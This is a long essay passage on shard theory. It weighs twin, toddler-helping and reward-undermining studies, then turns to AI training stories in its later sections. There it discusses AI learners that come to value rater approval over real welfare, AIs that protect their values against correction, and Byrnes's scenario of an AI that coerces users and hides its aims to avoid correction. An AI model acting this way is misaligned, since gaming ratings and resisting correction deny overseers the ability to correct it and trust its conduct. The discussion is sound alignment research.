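These children differ only in how strongly something rewards them, and none has a gene for valuing other people's happiness. Heritability rises because they keep learning. The formula overstates the effect, since real children keep having new experiences that differ from child to child. With enough such experiences, heritability would stop rising or even fall. Miller's essay also cites a review in which the heritability of personality declines slightly with age.

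Miller was wrong to say that shard theory predicts a fall in heritability, but this defence also means that heritability trends can't be used to test the theory. A learning account can explain a rise by saying that children gradually discover what rewards them, and a fall by saying that their lives become more different.

### Whether twin data could refute the theory

Filan pressed Pope on a similar problem. If twins who grew up apart turn out to be alike in how often they pray, it is hard to see how rewards for sugar and smiles could produce that. Pope suggested that people may differ genetically in how rewarding they find awe, and that genes might also affect how people respond to simple sights or sounds that tend to accompany religious gatherings. Both explanations are possible, but most human values go with some feeling or sensation, so a defender of shard theory could explain almost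 any result this way.

One reply to a reader of the 2022 essay recommends testing shard theory by checking its assumptions. The theory would fail if brains did not do reinforcement learning, and probably also if the mind consisted largely of separate inborn modules. A single heritability figure cannot show whether the mind is modular in this way, because reward circuits and inborn modules could both be heritable.

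Pope and others also argued from the size of the genome. It has about three billion base pairs, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. This shows that people must learn most of what they know, or that some simple rule must generate the connections. But a drive to care might need only a few circuits, which the genome has ample room to specify, so the argument does not show that people must learn to care.

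Byrnes accepts the argument about size and still believes in elaborate social drives. He estimates that describing the brain's inborn rewards would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Pope and Turner call the inborn rewards "crude", a word he would not have used. All three can explain the findings from twin studies by saying that rewards vary with people's genes, so those findings don't show how many of the rewards are social.

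Twin studies could help decide between the accounts if they measured other traits as well as kindness, because the accounts differ on which traits should share genes with kindness. Researchers can test whether one twin's score on one trait predicts the other twin's score on a different trait, and whether the prediction is better for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If it is, some of the same genes probably affect both traits.

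| Source of care | What the genes that affect caring should also affect |
|---|---|
| Smile detector | How rewarding a baby finds smiles |
| Spillover | How strongly a child learns from her own pain and pleasure |
| Byrnes's circuit | How strongly a child reacts when she notices a person, including her wish for approval and her pleasure at a rival's bad luck |
| Other people's feedback | How rewarding a child finds praise |

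A defender would have to commit to one of these before seeing the data. If babies who found smiles unusually rewarding grew up no kinder than others, and neither did their twins, the smile detector would be a much less plausible explanation. Defenders could still keep shard theory by proposing another reward, but each such change would bring it closer to Byrnes's account.

Some evidence suggests that attention to people matters. Rachael Bedford and colleagues showed 213 five-week-old babies a face and a red ball. They reported in 2015 that babies who followed the face less, relative to the ball, had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. Nobody had yet rewarded these babies for helping when their attention was tested. The finding supports Pope's suggestion that genes could influence values by directing attention, but it fits Byrnes's circuit equally well, since a child who seldom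 looks at people would seldom trigger it. The babies were not twins, so the study can't show whether the difference in attention was genetic.

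## Whether rewards and upbringing make children more caring

If reinforcement teaches children to care about others, changing a child's experiences should change how much she cares. Researchers cannot assign newborns to warm or cold families, but they can vary how an adult plays with a toddler for a few minutes, or what happens just after the toddler helps. Some of the best-known results seem to contradict the learning accounts, because toddlers help without being rewarded and help less after a reward.

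### Helping that nobody asked for

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 children aged 18 months several chances to help a man they hardly knew. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and tried unsuccessfully to reach it, or bumped into a closed cupboard with his arms full. He neither thanked nor rewarded the children, but all but two helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They rarely handed back things he had thrown down on purpose.

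Later work strengthened the result. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that infants and chimpanzees helped as much without a reward as with one. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers help whether or not others are there to see it, and even when the person does not know she needs help, for instance because she is facing away. Some infants also give up food. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, 23 infants gave fruit to an adult who begged for it, and ten gave him every piece, although he kept it all.

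So toddlers do not help only for an immediate reward. The source of their readiness to help is less clear. Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, argue that it cannot come from upbringing alone, because children already help at 14 months, when they have had very few chances to be rewarded for it. But the psychologist Audun Dahl observed American families at home and found that they commonly encouraged, thanked and praised infants who joined in with chores.

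Early helping may not be a response to the other person's need, either. According to the review *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality*, infants first join in other people's activities without intending to benefit anyone, and acquire that intention over the second year. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, add that one-year-olds often play instead of helping, and may help because they like doing things with people. In *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, preschoolers favoured the person in greater need, but 18-month-olds did not. A toddler who hands back a peg could be continuing a give-and-take game that adults have enjoyed with her hundreds of times.

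### A few minutes with a ball

Before the test in 2006, the experimenters played with each child to put them at ease. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck, psychologists at Stanford, suspected that this play had affected the results. Medical Xpress' *Altruistic behavior may be governed more by relationships than instincts, psychologist finds* (2014) describes how they divided 34 one- and two-year-olds into two groups. In one, the experimenter and the child rolled a ball back and forth. In the other, each played with their own ball while the experimenter chatted just as much. The experimenter then knocked an object off the table. Children who had shared a ball were three times as likely to pick the object up. In a similar experiment with older children, they were twice as likely.

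Dweck took this as evidence that subtle experiences can produce behaviour that people call innate. The experiment shows that helping at this age depends heavily on what has just happened, though with only about 17 children in each group, the true difference could be much smaller than threefold. It does not show that play teaches concern. In Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit, a few minutes of friendly play could shift a stranger towards "friend", and an inborn drive would then lead the child to help. Rolling a ball to someone who is waiting for it is also practice in handing things over, which might itself make children more likely to help.

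Cortes Barragan's later work makes practice a less likely explanation. *Reciprocal play fuels the social construction of early altruism* (2016) reports that shared play led children to expect kindness from the other person, and that changing this expectation directly also changed how much they helped. Children helped more in several situations when their own parents played with them in this way. If the expectation matters, play increases helping partly because children learn from it whom to help.

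### What calms a two-year-old

A child who helps for thanks should be disappointed if somebody else helps first. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* with 36 children who had just turned two. Each child saw a man drop the last can he needed for a tower, or the crayon he was drawing with, and reach for it. In one group, the children were free to help, and ten of the twelve did. In the other two groups, parents held their children back. Another adult picked the object up in one of these groups, while in the other nobody did and the man gave up.

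Hepach and colleagues measured the children's pupils just before and just after, while the children watched coloured bubbles. Pupils widen when a person is aroused. The children's pupils were 11% wider afterwards if nobody had helped, but only 4% wider if either the child or the other adult had.

Neither being held back nor seeing the man still reaching can explain this, because the parents also held back the children who saw another adult help, and the man stopped reaching in every group. But pupil size reflects arousal, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so the study does not show that the children were equally pleased. They might also have been bothered by an unfinished tower rather than by a man in need. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) looked into this with 64 more children in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*. Their arousal rose when an adult responded to another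 adult's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison that involved no people.

The pupil study is good evidence against one thing a child might have learned, that handing objects to adults brings thanks, though people often cite it as evidence against learning in general. Under shard theory, a child could also learn to value the man having what he needs, and she would then not mind who picked up the can. The children in the study had had two years to learn this. BPS's *Two-year-olds seem to find helping others as rewarding as helping themselves* reports that Hepach and other colleagues read the emotions of nearly 100 two-year-olds from their body language, and found that the children seemed to enjoy helping somebody else about as much as helping themselves.

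### A toy for helping

The result that looks worst for the learning accounts comes from a 2008 study by Warneken and Tomasello. They tested children of about 20 months with an adult who kept dropping pens, paper balls and similar objects while she worked at a desk. Thirty-six children completed the experiment, twelve in each of three groups. In the first part, one group got a toy cube each time they helped. The cube was valuable because it jingled when the child dropped it into a special machine. The adult held out the cube while she was reaching and said, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised the second group. With the third, she took the object and went on working without a word.

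The second part began after a child had helped five times. Nobody got cubes or praise any more, and an attractive musical toy stood in the opposite corner, so children had to leave it to help. Over nine trials, the children who had received nothing helped 89% of the time and those who had received praise helped 81% of the time, which is not a reliable difference. Those who had received cubes helped 53% of the time.

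A reward seems to weaken a person's wish to do something for its own sake, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. In the classic demonstration, by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett in 1973, children who liked drawing drew less after receiving a reward they had been promised for it. A surprise reward did not have this effect.

Only twelve children received cubes, and two of them stopped helping altogether. The other ten must have averaged about 64%, still well below the other groups. Warneken and Tomasello included only children who had already helped five times, and they note that rewards might do some good when a child has little inclination to help.

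Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found something similar when sharing meant giving something up. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, and the child got three while the puppet got one. Some children got a small gift, such as a balloon, for giving up a marble, some got praise and some got neither. When the gifts stopped, the children who had received them shared less than the others. They also shared less when an adult handed out dice, which nobody had rewarded them for sharing.

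In that first study, with 48 children, the puppet had given the gifts and then refused to give more, so the children may have shared less because it had refused them. In a second study, with another 48, an experimenter gave the gifts instead. Children who had received gifts still shared fewer dice, but the difference with marbles was too small to be reliable on its own. They gave away as many stickers as the others, although they needed more prompting.

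Attempts to repeat the original experiment are hard to find. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a Spanish-language student replication with four-year-olds, found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping once the rewards ended. These children were twice as old as those in the 2008 study, and picking things up may have become routine for them. The undermining effect is plausible, but the evidence comes from few toddlers, nearly all tested by one group of researchers.

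### Teaching children to help

Experiments support the learning accounts too. Aronfreed and his colleague Paskal ran the first in the 1960s, to test Aronfreed's idea that children learn to enjoy other people's joy. Girls aged six to eight sat at a box with two levers. One lever sometimes delivered a sweet, and the other sometimes turned on a red light. Whenever the light came on, the experimenter exclaimed with delight and hugged the girl. Other girls got only the exclamation or only the hug.

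The experimenter then sat facing each girl and still showed delight at the light, but gave no more hugs. Girls who had received the delight and the hug together gave up sweets to produce the light more often than girls in the other groups. Hoping for another hug cannot explain the difference, because the girls who had received only hugs had as much reason to hope for one. In a second experiment, girls heard an unpleasant noise while the experimenter looked distressed. They were later more willing to stop the noise for another child than girls who had not experienced the noise and the distress together.

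Aronfreed and Paskal's results are what the delta rule would predict, and Zhang and Hackel have more recently done related work with adults. But Aronfreed and Paskal's experiments are old, they circulated as manuscripts and through Aronfreed's later writing, and six-year-olds already know a lot about pleasing adults.

In 2017, Dahl and colleagues gave much younger children, 69 infants between 13 and 18 months old, a series of simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among infants under 15 months, those who got encouragement and praise helped twice as often as those who didn't, and they kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement and praise stopped. Older infants helped about as much either way.

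So praise makes the most difference when helping is just beginning. That may be why it added nothing for Warneken and Tomasello's 20-month-olds, who were already helping almost every time. But the experiment does not separate praise from encouragement. An infant who hears "Can you get it for me?" learns what to do, and she may keep doing it because she has understood what the adult wants. Mothers praise older toddlers less than younger ones, perhaps because they have come to expect the help.

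*Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of how parents ask for help, followed 273 infants and their mothers in a farming area of Uganda, a Ugandan city, and in and around Durham, England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother asked her child to put three objects in a box. Vreden and colleagues scored from 0 to 3 how seriously and insistently she asked, and how much she pleaded or gave reasons. When the infants were 16 months old, and again at 22 months, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle, and did not thank the infants who picked them up.

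Infants with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more, in all three places and at both ages. Each extra point of insistence went with about 48% higher odds of helping, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. In England, where nearly every mother pleaded or explained, doing so more often made no difference to how much infants helped.

This could mean that children learn to help by having to do it. It could also mean that mothers insist more with children who tend to comply, or that insistent mothers and helpful children share genes. The differences between places do not follow the same pattern. Infants in the farming area helped the experimenter most, and their mothers were the most insistent, but infants in the Ugandan city helped no more than English infants, whose mothers insisted less. English infants put the most objects in the box. Vreden and colleagues suggest that a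 family's needs also matter. Rural Ugandan households depend on children's work from an early age. In an earlier comparison they describe, over 85% of Ugandan mothers expected an 18-month-old to help, compared with 35% of English mothers.

Insisting that an infant help may lead her to care about others, though it seems an odd way to teach care. If she picks up the cup because her mother has taught her that she must, she is learning obedience, but an infant who helps often will also often see somebody pleased. Guevara Beltran's *Helping in Times of Need Increases Dispositional Empathic Concern Over Time* (2023) followed 915 American adults for two years and found that giving help led to a small increase in concern for others.

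Other studies look at what parents value and talk about. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026) studied Latino families in the United States and found that four-to-seven-year-olds were more generous if their caregivers held strong values about kindness. In 2013 Celia Brownell and colleagues watched parents read picture books with toddlers. The toddlers who helped and shared most had parents who got them to name and explain the characters' feelings. How much the parents themselves talked about feelings mattered less. Getting a child to explain a character's feelings makes the child think about somebody else's feelings, which credit assignment would need. But the causation could also run the other way, because a child who already takes an interest in feelings is easier to get talking about them.

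### When early care is missing

Neglected or abused children have had very different rewards from other children. In 1985 Mary Main and Carol George observed how ten abused toddlers and ten others from families under similar stress reacted when another child cried in day care. Several of the toddlers who hadn't been abused looked concerned or sad. None of the abused toddlers did, and some became frightened or angry or hit the crying child.

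Learning offers an obvious explanation. In these children's homes, crying may often have come just before a blow, so the children may have learned to treat another child's crying as a sign of danger. But twenty children is a very small sample, and, as with the psychopaths from abusive homes, they got their genes as well as their upbringing from their parents.

An experiment in Romania avoids that problem. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 young children in institutions, where a few staff looked after many children in shifts, and randomly assigned half of them to foster families. In 2015, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about age 12, the children who had started life in an institution had more callous-unemotional traits than other Romanian children. Foster care reduced these traits in boys, but girls showed no such benefit. The reduction in boys seemed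 to depend on how the caregiver responded when the child was distressed, rather than on general warmth.

Because the assignment was random, genes cannot explain why the fostered boys did better. The finding about caregivers fits Heyes's view that children learn to pick up other people's feelings from adults who react to theirs. This finding is less secure, because the caregivers' behaviour was not randomly assigned and an effect that appears in only one sex may be partly luck.

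Deprivation does not isolate the effect of reinforcement, however, because children in these institutions lacked conversation, play and individual attention as well as praise, and many fell behind in almost everything. An inborn drive might also need ordinary experience to develop. In Byrnes's account, whom a child sees as a friend depends partly on who has been good to the child, so a child nobody has been good to might have a normally working circuit and still see few people as friends. The Romanian results show that upbringing affects how much children care, but every account in which experience plays a part predicts that.

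### What a cube could teach

A toy cube and a grateful smile can both reward helping, yet the cube makes children help less. Shard theory's first explanation is that the two rewards strengthen different thoughts. The adult holds out the cube and talks about it while the child is deciding, so the child is thinking something like "help and get a cube", and the reward strengthens that thought. A child who gets only a smile is more likely to be thinking about the person, so the smile strengthens the thought "she will be happy". When the cubes stop, the thought of getting one no longer gives the child a reason to help.

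This explains why a reward might fail to build care, but not why the rewarded children helped less than children who had received nothing. Both groups presumably arrived with the same wish to help, and crediting a new thought does not take credit away from an old one.

The delta rule shows the difficulty. Suppose each child starts with a weight of 0.4 on "she gets what she needs", where "she" is the adult, and that seeing this happen is in fact worth 0.4 to the child. A cube is worth another 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a child doesn't yet know what a cube is worth, the first one brings a prediction error of 0.6, which raises the weights of "I get a cube" and "she gets what she needs" equally. After five cubes, each weight has risen by about 0.2. The child now values helping without a cube at 0.6, so she should help more than the children who got nothing. If the child already knew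 what a cube was worth from playing with the machine, there is no prediction error. Her weight for the adult's need stays at 0.4, and she should help as much as the children who got nothing.

| What happened in the first part | Weight of "she gets what she needs" | Value of helping once the cubes stop |
|---|---|---|
| No cubes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cubes whose worth she had to learn | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cubes whose worth she already knew | 0.40 | 0.40 |
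| The same, but thoughts of cubes now halve her attention to the adult's need | 0.40 | 0.20 |

She falls below the children who got nothing only in the last row, which also assumes that having one thought can make another less prominent. If reward has made "help and get a cube" what comes to mind when this adult reaches, the child may think less about what the adult needs. In the calculation, the feature for the adult's need then drops from 1 to 0.5, so it has less influence even though its weight is unchanged.

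The assumption fits shard theory, in which shards can favour different plans and the baby has to learn to settle on one. It also explains Lepper's result. A child who doesn't expect a reward isn't thinking about one when she picks up the crayon, so the thought gets no credit and can't crowd out her interest in drawing. But Pope and Turner's account of the smile didn't require the assumption, and nobody has measured what the toddlers were thinking about. If the children with cubes had helped more than the others, a shard theorist could have used the second row of the table to explain that result too.

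Disappointment might explain the result instead. In the 1940s Leo Crespi found that rats ran more slowly for a small amount of food if they were used to a large amount than if they had always received the small one. The basic delta rule does not predict this either, but the effect is well established in research on learning from reward and has nothing to do with altruism. The toddlers may have been similarly disappointed to help for nothing after helping for cubes. Rats usually recover, but Ulber and colleagues found no sign that the toddlers did so from one trial to the next. However, each test had at most three trials.

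The standard explanation is that children start out finding helping worthwhile in itself, and that a reward replaces this intrinsic motivation. In one version, a person looks back at her own behaviour and concludes that she did it for the reward. In another, the reward feels like an attempt to control her. A finding by Chernyak and Kushnir (2013) fits the first version. Preschoolers who gave something up to share with one individual later shared more with another, and Chernyak and Kushnir suggest that children infer from a difficult free choice that they are the sort of person who shares. Another possible explanation, based on credit assignment, is that a difficult choice makes a child think harder about the recipient.

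Warneken and Tomasello used this explanation to predict the fall in helping before they ran their study, which counts in its favour. It is less clear how a child of 20 months loses her motivation, since she can hardly be reflecting on why she did something. Warneken and Tomasello make the same point, and suggest that she may come to see helping as a means to something better, which is close to saying that the credit went to the cube.

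An intrinsic motive can be learned. A child who has learned to love drawing, for example, is intrinsically motivated to draw. Ulber and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the motive to share was there from the beginning or children acquired it from others and internalized it in their first three years. Intrinsic motivation describes the motive a child has by the time she reaches the laboratory, so it does not directly compete with shard theory, which is about how she got that motive.

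The undermining effect counts against the simplest view of reinforcement, on which any reward for helping makes a child more caring. Shard theory can explain the effect only with an addition, either competition between thoughts or disappointment. The effect is also a problem for the smile detector. The children who received no reward helped about thirteen times in all, for an adult who never thanked them. If only smiles and thanks had made helping worthwhile, its value would have fallen to about a quarter of its starting level at a learning rate of 0.1, yet these children helped the most. Either they learn much more slowly than that from unthanked help, or they find it rewarding to see someone get what she needs.

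### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The 2008 experiment changed both what the children received and what they were thinking about. A better experiment would vary these separately, using four groups of toddlers. Two groups would be promised the same cube and then given it. The experimenter would talk to one of these groups about the cube as she handed it over, and to the other about the person being helped, who needs her crayon and can now finish her picture. The other two groups would get no cube, with one hearing the remarks about the person and the other hearing nothing.

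All four groups would then have chances to help without rewards, first on the same day and again a week later, with a different adult in a room without cubes. The second test matters because the gifts in Ulber and colleagues' experiments stayed in a clear bucket beside the child until the end. That could be why gifts for sharing marbles also affected the sharing of dice.

| Explanation | Cube, with talk about the cube | Cube, with talk about the person | A week later, no cubes in sight |
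|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts compete for attention | Less helping | Little or no loss | Helping recovers |
| Disappointment | Less helping | Less helping | Helping recovers |
| The reward replaced the motive to help | Less helping | Less helping | Helping stays low |

Judging by how much the children in 2008 varied, researchers would need nearly 40 children in each group, rather than twelve, to have a good chance of detecting an effect half the size.

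They would also need to find out what the children had come to want, because a toddler who hands over every dropped object may be doing it from habit. The adult could reach for a cup with a hole in it while an intact one stood nearby. Alia Martin and Kristina Olson found in 2013 that three-year-olds often ignore such a request and give the cup that works. If talk about the person had directed the credit to her need, the children who heard it should choose the intact cup more often, including those rewarded with cubes. If the rewarded children instead helped less than unrewarded children who heard the same words, and still did so a week later, shard theory's explanation could not be defended by appealing to competing thoughts or passing disappointment.

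## A training story for artificial learners

AI developers choose the rewards their systems get and can at least try to look inside the networks, whereas researchers cannot choose what a toddler finds rewarding or see what she was thinking when she handed over the crayon. So if reinforcement can teach a child to care about people, it may also be possible to train an AI system to care. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed writing plans for such training as training stories, step-by-step accounts of how a training process would produce a model with the intended motives.

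In 2022, Turner wrote a training story about an AI that wants to make diamonds. He chose diamonds to leave aside the question of what people value. For the same reason, he counts the story as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes a lot of diamonds. Turner was not predicting how developers would build advanced AI. He thought language models were a more likely route to advanced AI than the robot in his story, and he expected many of his details to be wrong.

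### Teaching a machine to want diamonds

A large network first learns to predict images, text and other recordings, and so acquires many concepts, including that of a diamond. It then learns to imitate people moving around in simulations, including some who head for diamonds because they want them. By the time the network gets its first reward, it can control a robot and recognise a diamond.

The trainers now reward the robot for approaching diamonds. "If there is a diamond, go to it" is a simple rule that fits these rewards, but so is "go to shiny things". The trainers therefore swap the diamond for other objects, such as a sapphire, a shiny white stone or five chairs, and penalise the robot for approaching them. They can also check which features a diamond activates inside the network, and design the scenes so that only the diamond feature predicts reward.

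The delta rule shows why this should work. Suppose "diamond" and "shiny" are both present whenever the robot approaches a diamond, and each approach earns a reward of 1. Each weight settles at 0.5, so the robot expects 0.5 from a shiny fake. If approaching a fake then gives a reward of −1, the weight of "shiny" moves towards −1 and the weight of "diamond" towards 2. The robot still expects 1 from a real diamond, but it avoids fakes.

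Turner wants this to happen early, before the network understands that anyone is training it. A network that doesn't know about the training cannot pretend to want diamonds to get through it. He does not require perfect rewards, because trainers who sometimes reward the wrong thing by accident will strengthen a few irrelevant habits, such as turning round near a wall. The trainers also don't have to define a diamond exactly, because the robot will be drawn most strongly to typical ones.

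The tasks then get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, and each ends with a diamond. Because a diamond is present whenever the robot is rewarded, its interest in diamonds grows more than any other interest. It also comes to value winning games, gaining power and, more weakly, reward itself and human approval. The trainers once reward it for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to a guaranteed two, which strengthens its interest in large numbers of diamonds.

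Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds, it can foresee that losing this desire would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to keep the desire. People who refuse heroin protect their values in a similar way, but the AI can also read its own weights, test a change on a copy of itself, and go back to an earlier version if its values have shifted.

### Replacing the diamond with a person

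Turner says that diamonds are easier than human values, though he expects similar stories about human values to be possible. He has in mind an AI whose goals include really helping people, rather than one that perfectly maximises what they value. The trainers could keep each step of his story and replace the diamond with the thought "this person is doing well".

Learning the concept of welfare may be the easiest step. Human writing contains many descriptions of people who are ill, lonely or relieved, and a network can learn from them. People disagree far more about what makes a life go well than about what counts as a diamond. But the two-year-old with the toy has no definition of welfare. She learns the concept from typical cases, such as recovering from an illness, and a machine could do the same.

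Improving a person's welfare is harder to reward than reaching a diamond. A camera can show whether the robot has reached the diamond, but nobody can see welfare directly, so trainers have to rely on signs such as a smile, a blood test or the person's own rating. These signs can also come too early or too late. A loan may delight a gambler today and ruin him next year, and credit assignment would then require tracing the harm back through a year of actions.

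People, unlike diamonds, also react to what the robot does, and it can make a person believe that she is better off when she isn't. To rule out mistaken lessons, the trainers need scenes in which someone's welfare improves without the things that usually accompany it, and scenes in which those things appear without any improvement.

| Scene | Trainers' response | Lesson this teaches or rules out |
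|---|---|---|
| A man enjoys flattery that does him no good | Penalty | Rules out "please people" |
| A toddler screams when the robot takes scissors away | Reward | Rules out "never upset anyone" |
| A woman recovers at home after the robot sends medicine | Reward | Rules out "help only people in view" |
| A patient gets worse, but the trainers think she is better | Reward, by mistake | Teaches "convince the trainers" |

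Trainers can stage scenes like the first three, where they know the truth, but not a correction for the last one, where they don't know they are making a mistake.

Turner's point that occasional mistakes do little harm applies to random slips, but mistakes about welfare often follow a pattern. A rater who enjoys flattery will overrate it every time, and a learner can discover this.

Suppose a learner gives a weight of 1 to "she is doing well" and 0 to "the rater will approve". In the first of every ten rewarded cases, the rater approves of flattery that did the person no good. In the other nine, the person really is better off and the rater approves. Each reward is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first time flattery works, the learner expects no reward and gets 1. Only "the rater will approve" is true in this case, so only its weight changes, rising to 0.1. The learner then expects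 1.1 from its next real success and gets only 1, so both weights fall slightly.

| Rewarded cases so far | Weight of "she is doing well" | Weight of "the rater will approve" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The learner ends up caring mostly about approval, even though nine-tenths of its rewards came from helping someone. If the rater had instead missed a random tenth of the real benefits, the weight of "she is doing well" would have stayed around 0.9, because no other feature would have predicted the reward better.

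Approval also causes trouble in the later tasks. In Turner's story, the AI's wish for human approval stays weak because few of its rewards depend on approval. If the rewards come from people's ratings, almost all of them depend on approval, so by the same reasoning the wish for it should become strong. The step that makes the AI want more diamonds is also awkward to apply to people, because an AI that wanted as many people as possible to be doing well might prefer creating new happy people to looking after existing ones.

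The last step, in which the AI protects its desire for diamonds, changes most. This protection helps the trainers because they wanted the AI to have that desire. But an AI that had learned to want people to look pleased would protect that desire just as carefully, and would resist anyone who tried to correct it. So the trainers have to get the value right before the AI can defend it.

Even a correct value might not carry over to new situations. Turner asks what would happen to an AI's desire to be near diamonds if it thought it was a robot and then found out that it was a program running on many servers. Similarly, an AI that learned the concept of "this person" from people in front of its camera might not apply it to someone it knew only as a row in a data table.

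### Copying the process that makes people care

Pope told Filan that the best way to give an AI good values is to have it form them, as far as possible, by the same process that forms people's values. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but only the painter's copy keeps some of the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, if those turn out to matter.

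Pope thinks developers are in this position with human values. They can usually train a network to do anything they can measure, so he worries about what nobody has thought of measuring. Yudkowsky's example is boredom. An AI that respected every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with repeats of one perfect experience.

Filan asked why developers shouldn't instead look for a way to give an AI whatever goal they choose. Pope doubts that such a method exists. He thinks goals are by-products of training, and that an AI has no separate place where developers could insert one.

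Pope thinks that by 2023 developers were already copying most of the human learning process. They pretrain a language model to predict text and then adjust it with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, which matches his picture of the brain. But a child gets rewards from birth, while a language model usually gets them only after pretraining. He pointed to a method that narrows this gap by scoring the training text throughout pretraining.

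He therefore sees little reason to simulate a childhood. He expects that most changes to make training more like a brain's would either not matter or have effects that larger models will show anyway. Experiments near the scale of a human brain would also need more computing power than he and his colleagues had. And he would rather leave out some features of the brain, such as a person's ability to rethink her entire morality without anyone noticing. GPT-4 changed only when its developers trained it, on text they could read.

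This fits badly with the painting analogy. The process was to be copied because nobody knows which parts of it matter, so it is risky to leave out hunger, parents and playmates. To show that human values form reliably, Pope pointed to people who developed in unusual ways. Besides blind people, he mentioned people who have had only one half of the brain since soon after birth and who behave much like everyone else. But these people still had human reward circuits, human bodies and usually families. Their lives show that values can still form after large changes to the senses and the brain's layout, but a language model's training differs from a human upbringing much more than that.

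Pope also addressed the problem of mistaken ratings, arguing that networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little from one situation to the next. "Always be honest" is such a rule, whereas "Be honest unless this rater won't notice" requires the network to track small clues about each rater. Filan replied that one could also describe "Do whatever gets a high rating" as the simple rule, with honesty requiring the network to track the cases in which ratings and real benefit differ.

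Pope agreed that training pushes a network towards what people rate highly, but he didn't expect the network to seize control of the ratings. He thought training makes a network repeat the kinds of thinking that earned high ratings, just as reward shapes a person without becoming her goal. He also thought developers don't have to reproduce every human value. An AI would only need to want to go on being good, which he considered much easier to learn. That would help only if the AI's idea of "good" didn't already mean "highly rated".

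### Values that resemble the target

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Turner's training story would work even for diamonds. He expects the AI to learn a mix of values that were correlated with diamonds in training. It might value glittering things, stones with a certain cut, or being near a diamond, rather than the existence of diamonds. Tasks that require thought would also strengthen goals connected with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Once the AI reflects on its values, it has to resolve the conflicts between them, and Soares sees no reason why it should resolve them in favor of diamonds.

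He gives human care as an example. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about people she cannot see, or decide that she need not care so much about those she can. People also do not always side with their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents, feel slightly uneasy about it, and conclude on reflection that the unease was right.

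Turner agreed that the AI would have other values, but asked why Soares expected them to replace the desire for diamonds instead of existing beside it. If that desire is strong when the AI settles on its lasting goals, it will count against any choice that leads to no diamonds. The AI can also divide resources among its values. If it wanted both diamonds and staples, it could use some comets for each. Turner thinks a value is most at risk when it directly conflicts with stronger ones, as the pleasure of mocking people conflicts with kindness.

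The learning rule partly determines whether a similar value replaces the intended one or joins it. In the example with the flattered rater, the delta rule made approval replace welfare. If each change had instead been multiplied by the reward, as in the earlier calculation about the girl's chance of helping, the weight of "she is doing well" would never have fallen, and the learner would have wanted both. Turner's story uses policy-gradient learning, whose simplest form works this way. But many practical versions compare each reward with the expected one, so a lower reward than expected can weaken a value.

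One commenter thought that the values most involved in planning would determine the outcome. A desire for power or knowledge is useful in almost any task, so it would help shape the AI's reflection. Care might be more like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing some, which few people would defend as a principle. Another commenter suggested training the AI to reflect and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants diamonds. If the aim were care for people instead, trainers would have to know whether the AI meant its conclusion, and an AI that can reflect on its values may well be able to guess what the trainers hope to hear.

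Other commenters looked to human evolution for evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet it produced people who have many other desires and use contraception. One commenter stressed that most people still have children and seem to value them for their own sake, so a value can persist in intelligent beings even if nobody designed their training well. The reply was that birth rates that stay below replacement for long enough still lead to no descendants.

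Partial success is also worth less with people than with diamonds. An AI that divides its efforts between diamonds and staples still makes many diamonds, whereas an AI that cares about people but wants power more might look after them well only until they get in its way.

### Kindness that ends when it stops paying

Byrnes objects to the reward itself. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed that future AI systems learn mostly from their own experience. A network would combine measurements into a reward that suited the user's goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust the mixture over time based on the user's satisfaction.

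In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes describes how a capable AI could score well without doing what the user wanted. It could force the user to exercise on pain of death, drug them to make them sleep, or attach their step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward included signs of happiness, the AI could threaten or alter people to get more of them. Letting users adjust the mix of reward signals does not help if every possible mix rewards something dangerous.

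Byrnes expects this type of AI to treat people well only as long as doing so serves its own goals, since understanding people would not make it care about them. Its developers would correct any bad behaviour they noticed, and Byrnes thinks this would work well until the AI could foresee the corrections and avoid them by hiding what it wanted.

Pope and Turner could reply that an AI need not want whatever its reward function rewards. Byrnes agrees, and like them he cites people who avoid addictive drugs. But he counts this mismatch as a second way for training to go wrong. If the reward function rewards the wrong things and the AI also learns to want something other than what is rewarded, the AI would care about others only if the two errors happened to cancel out.

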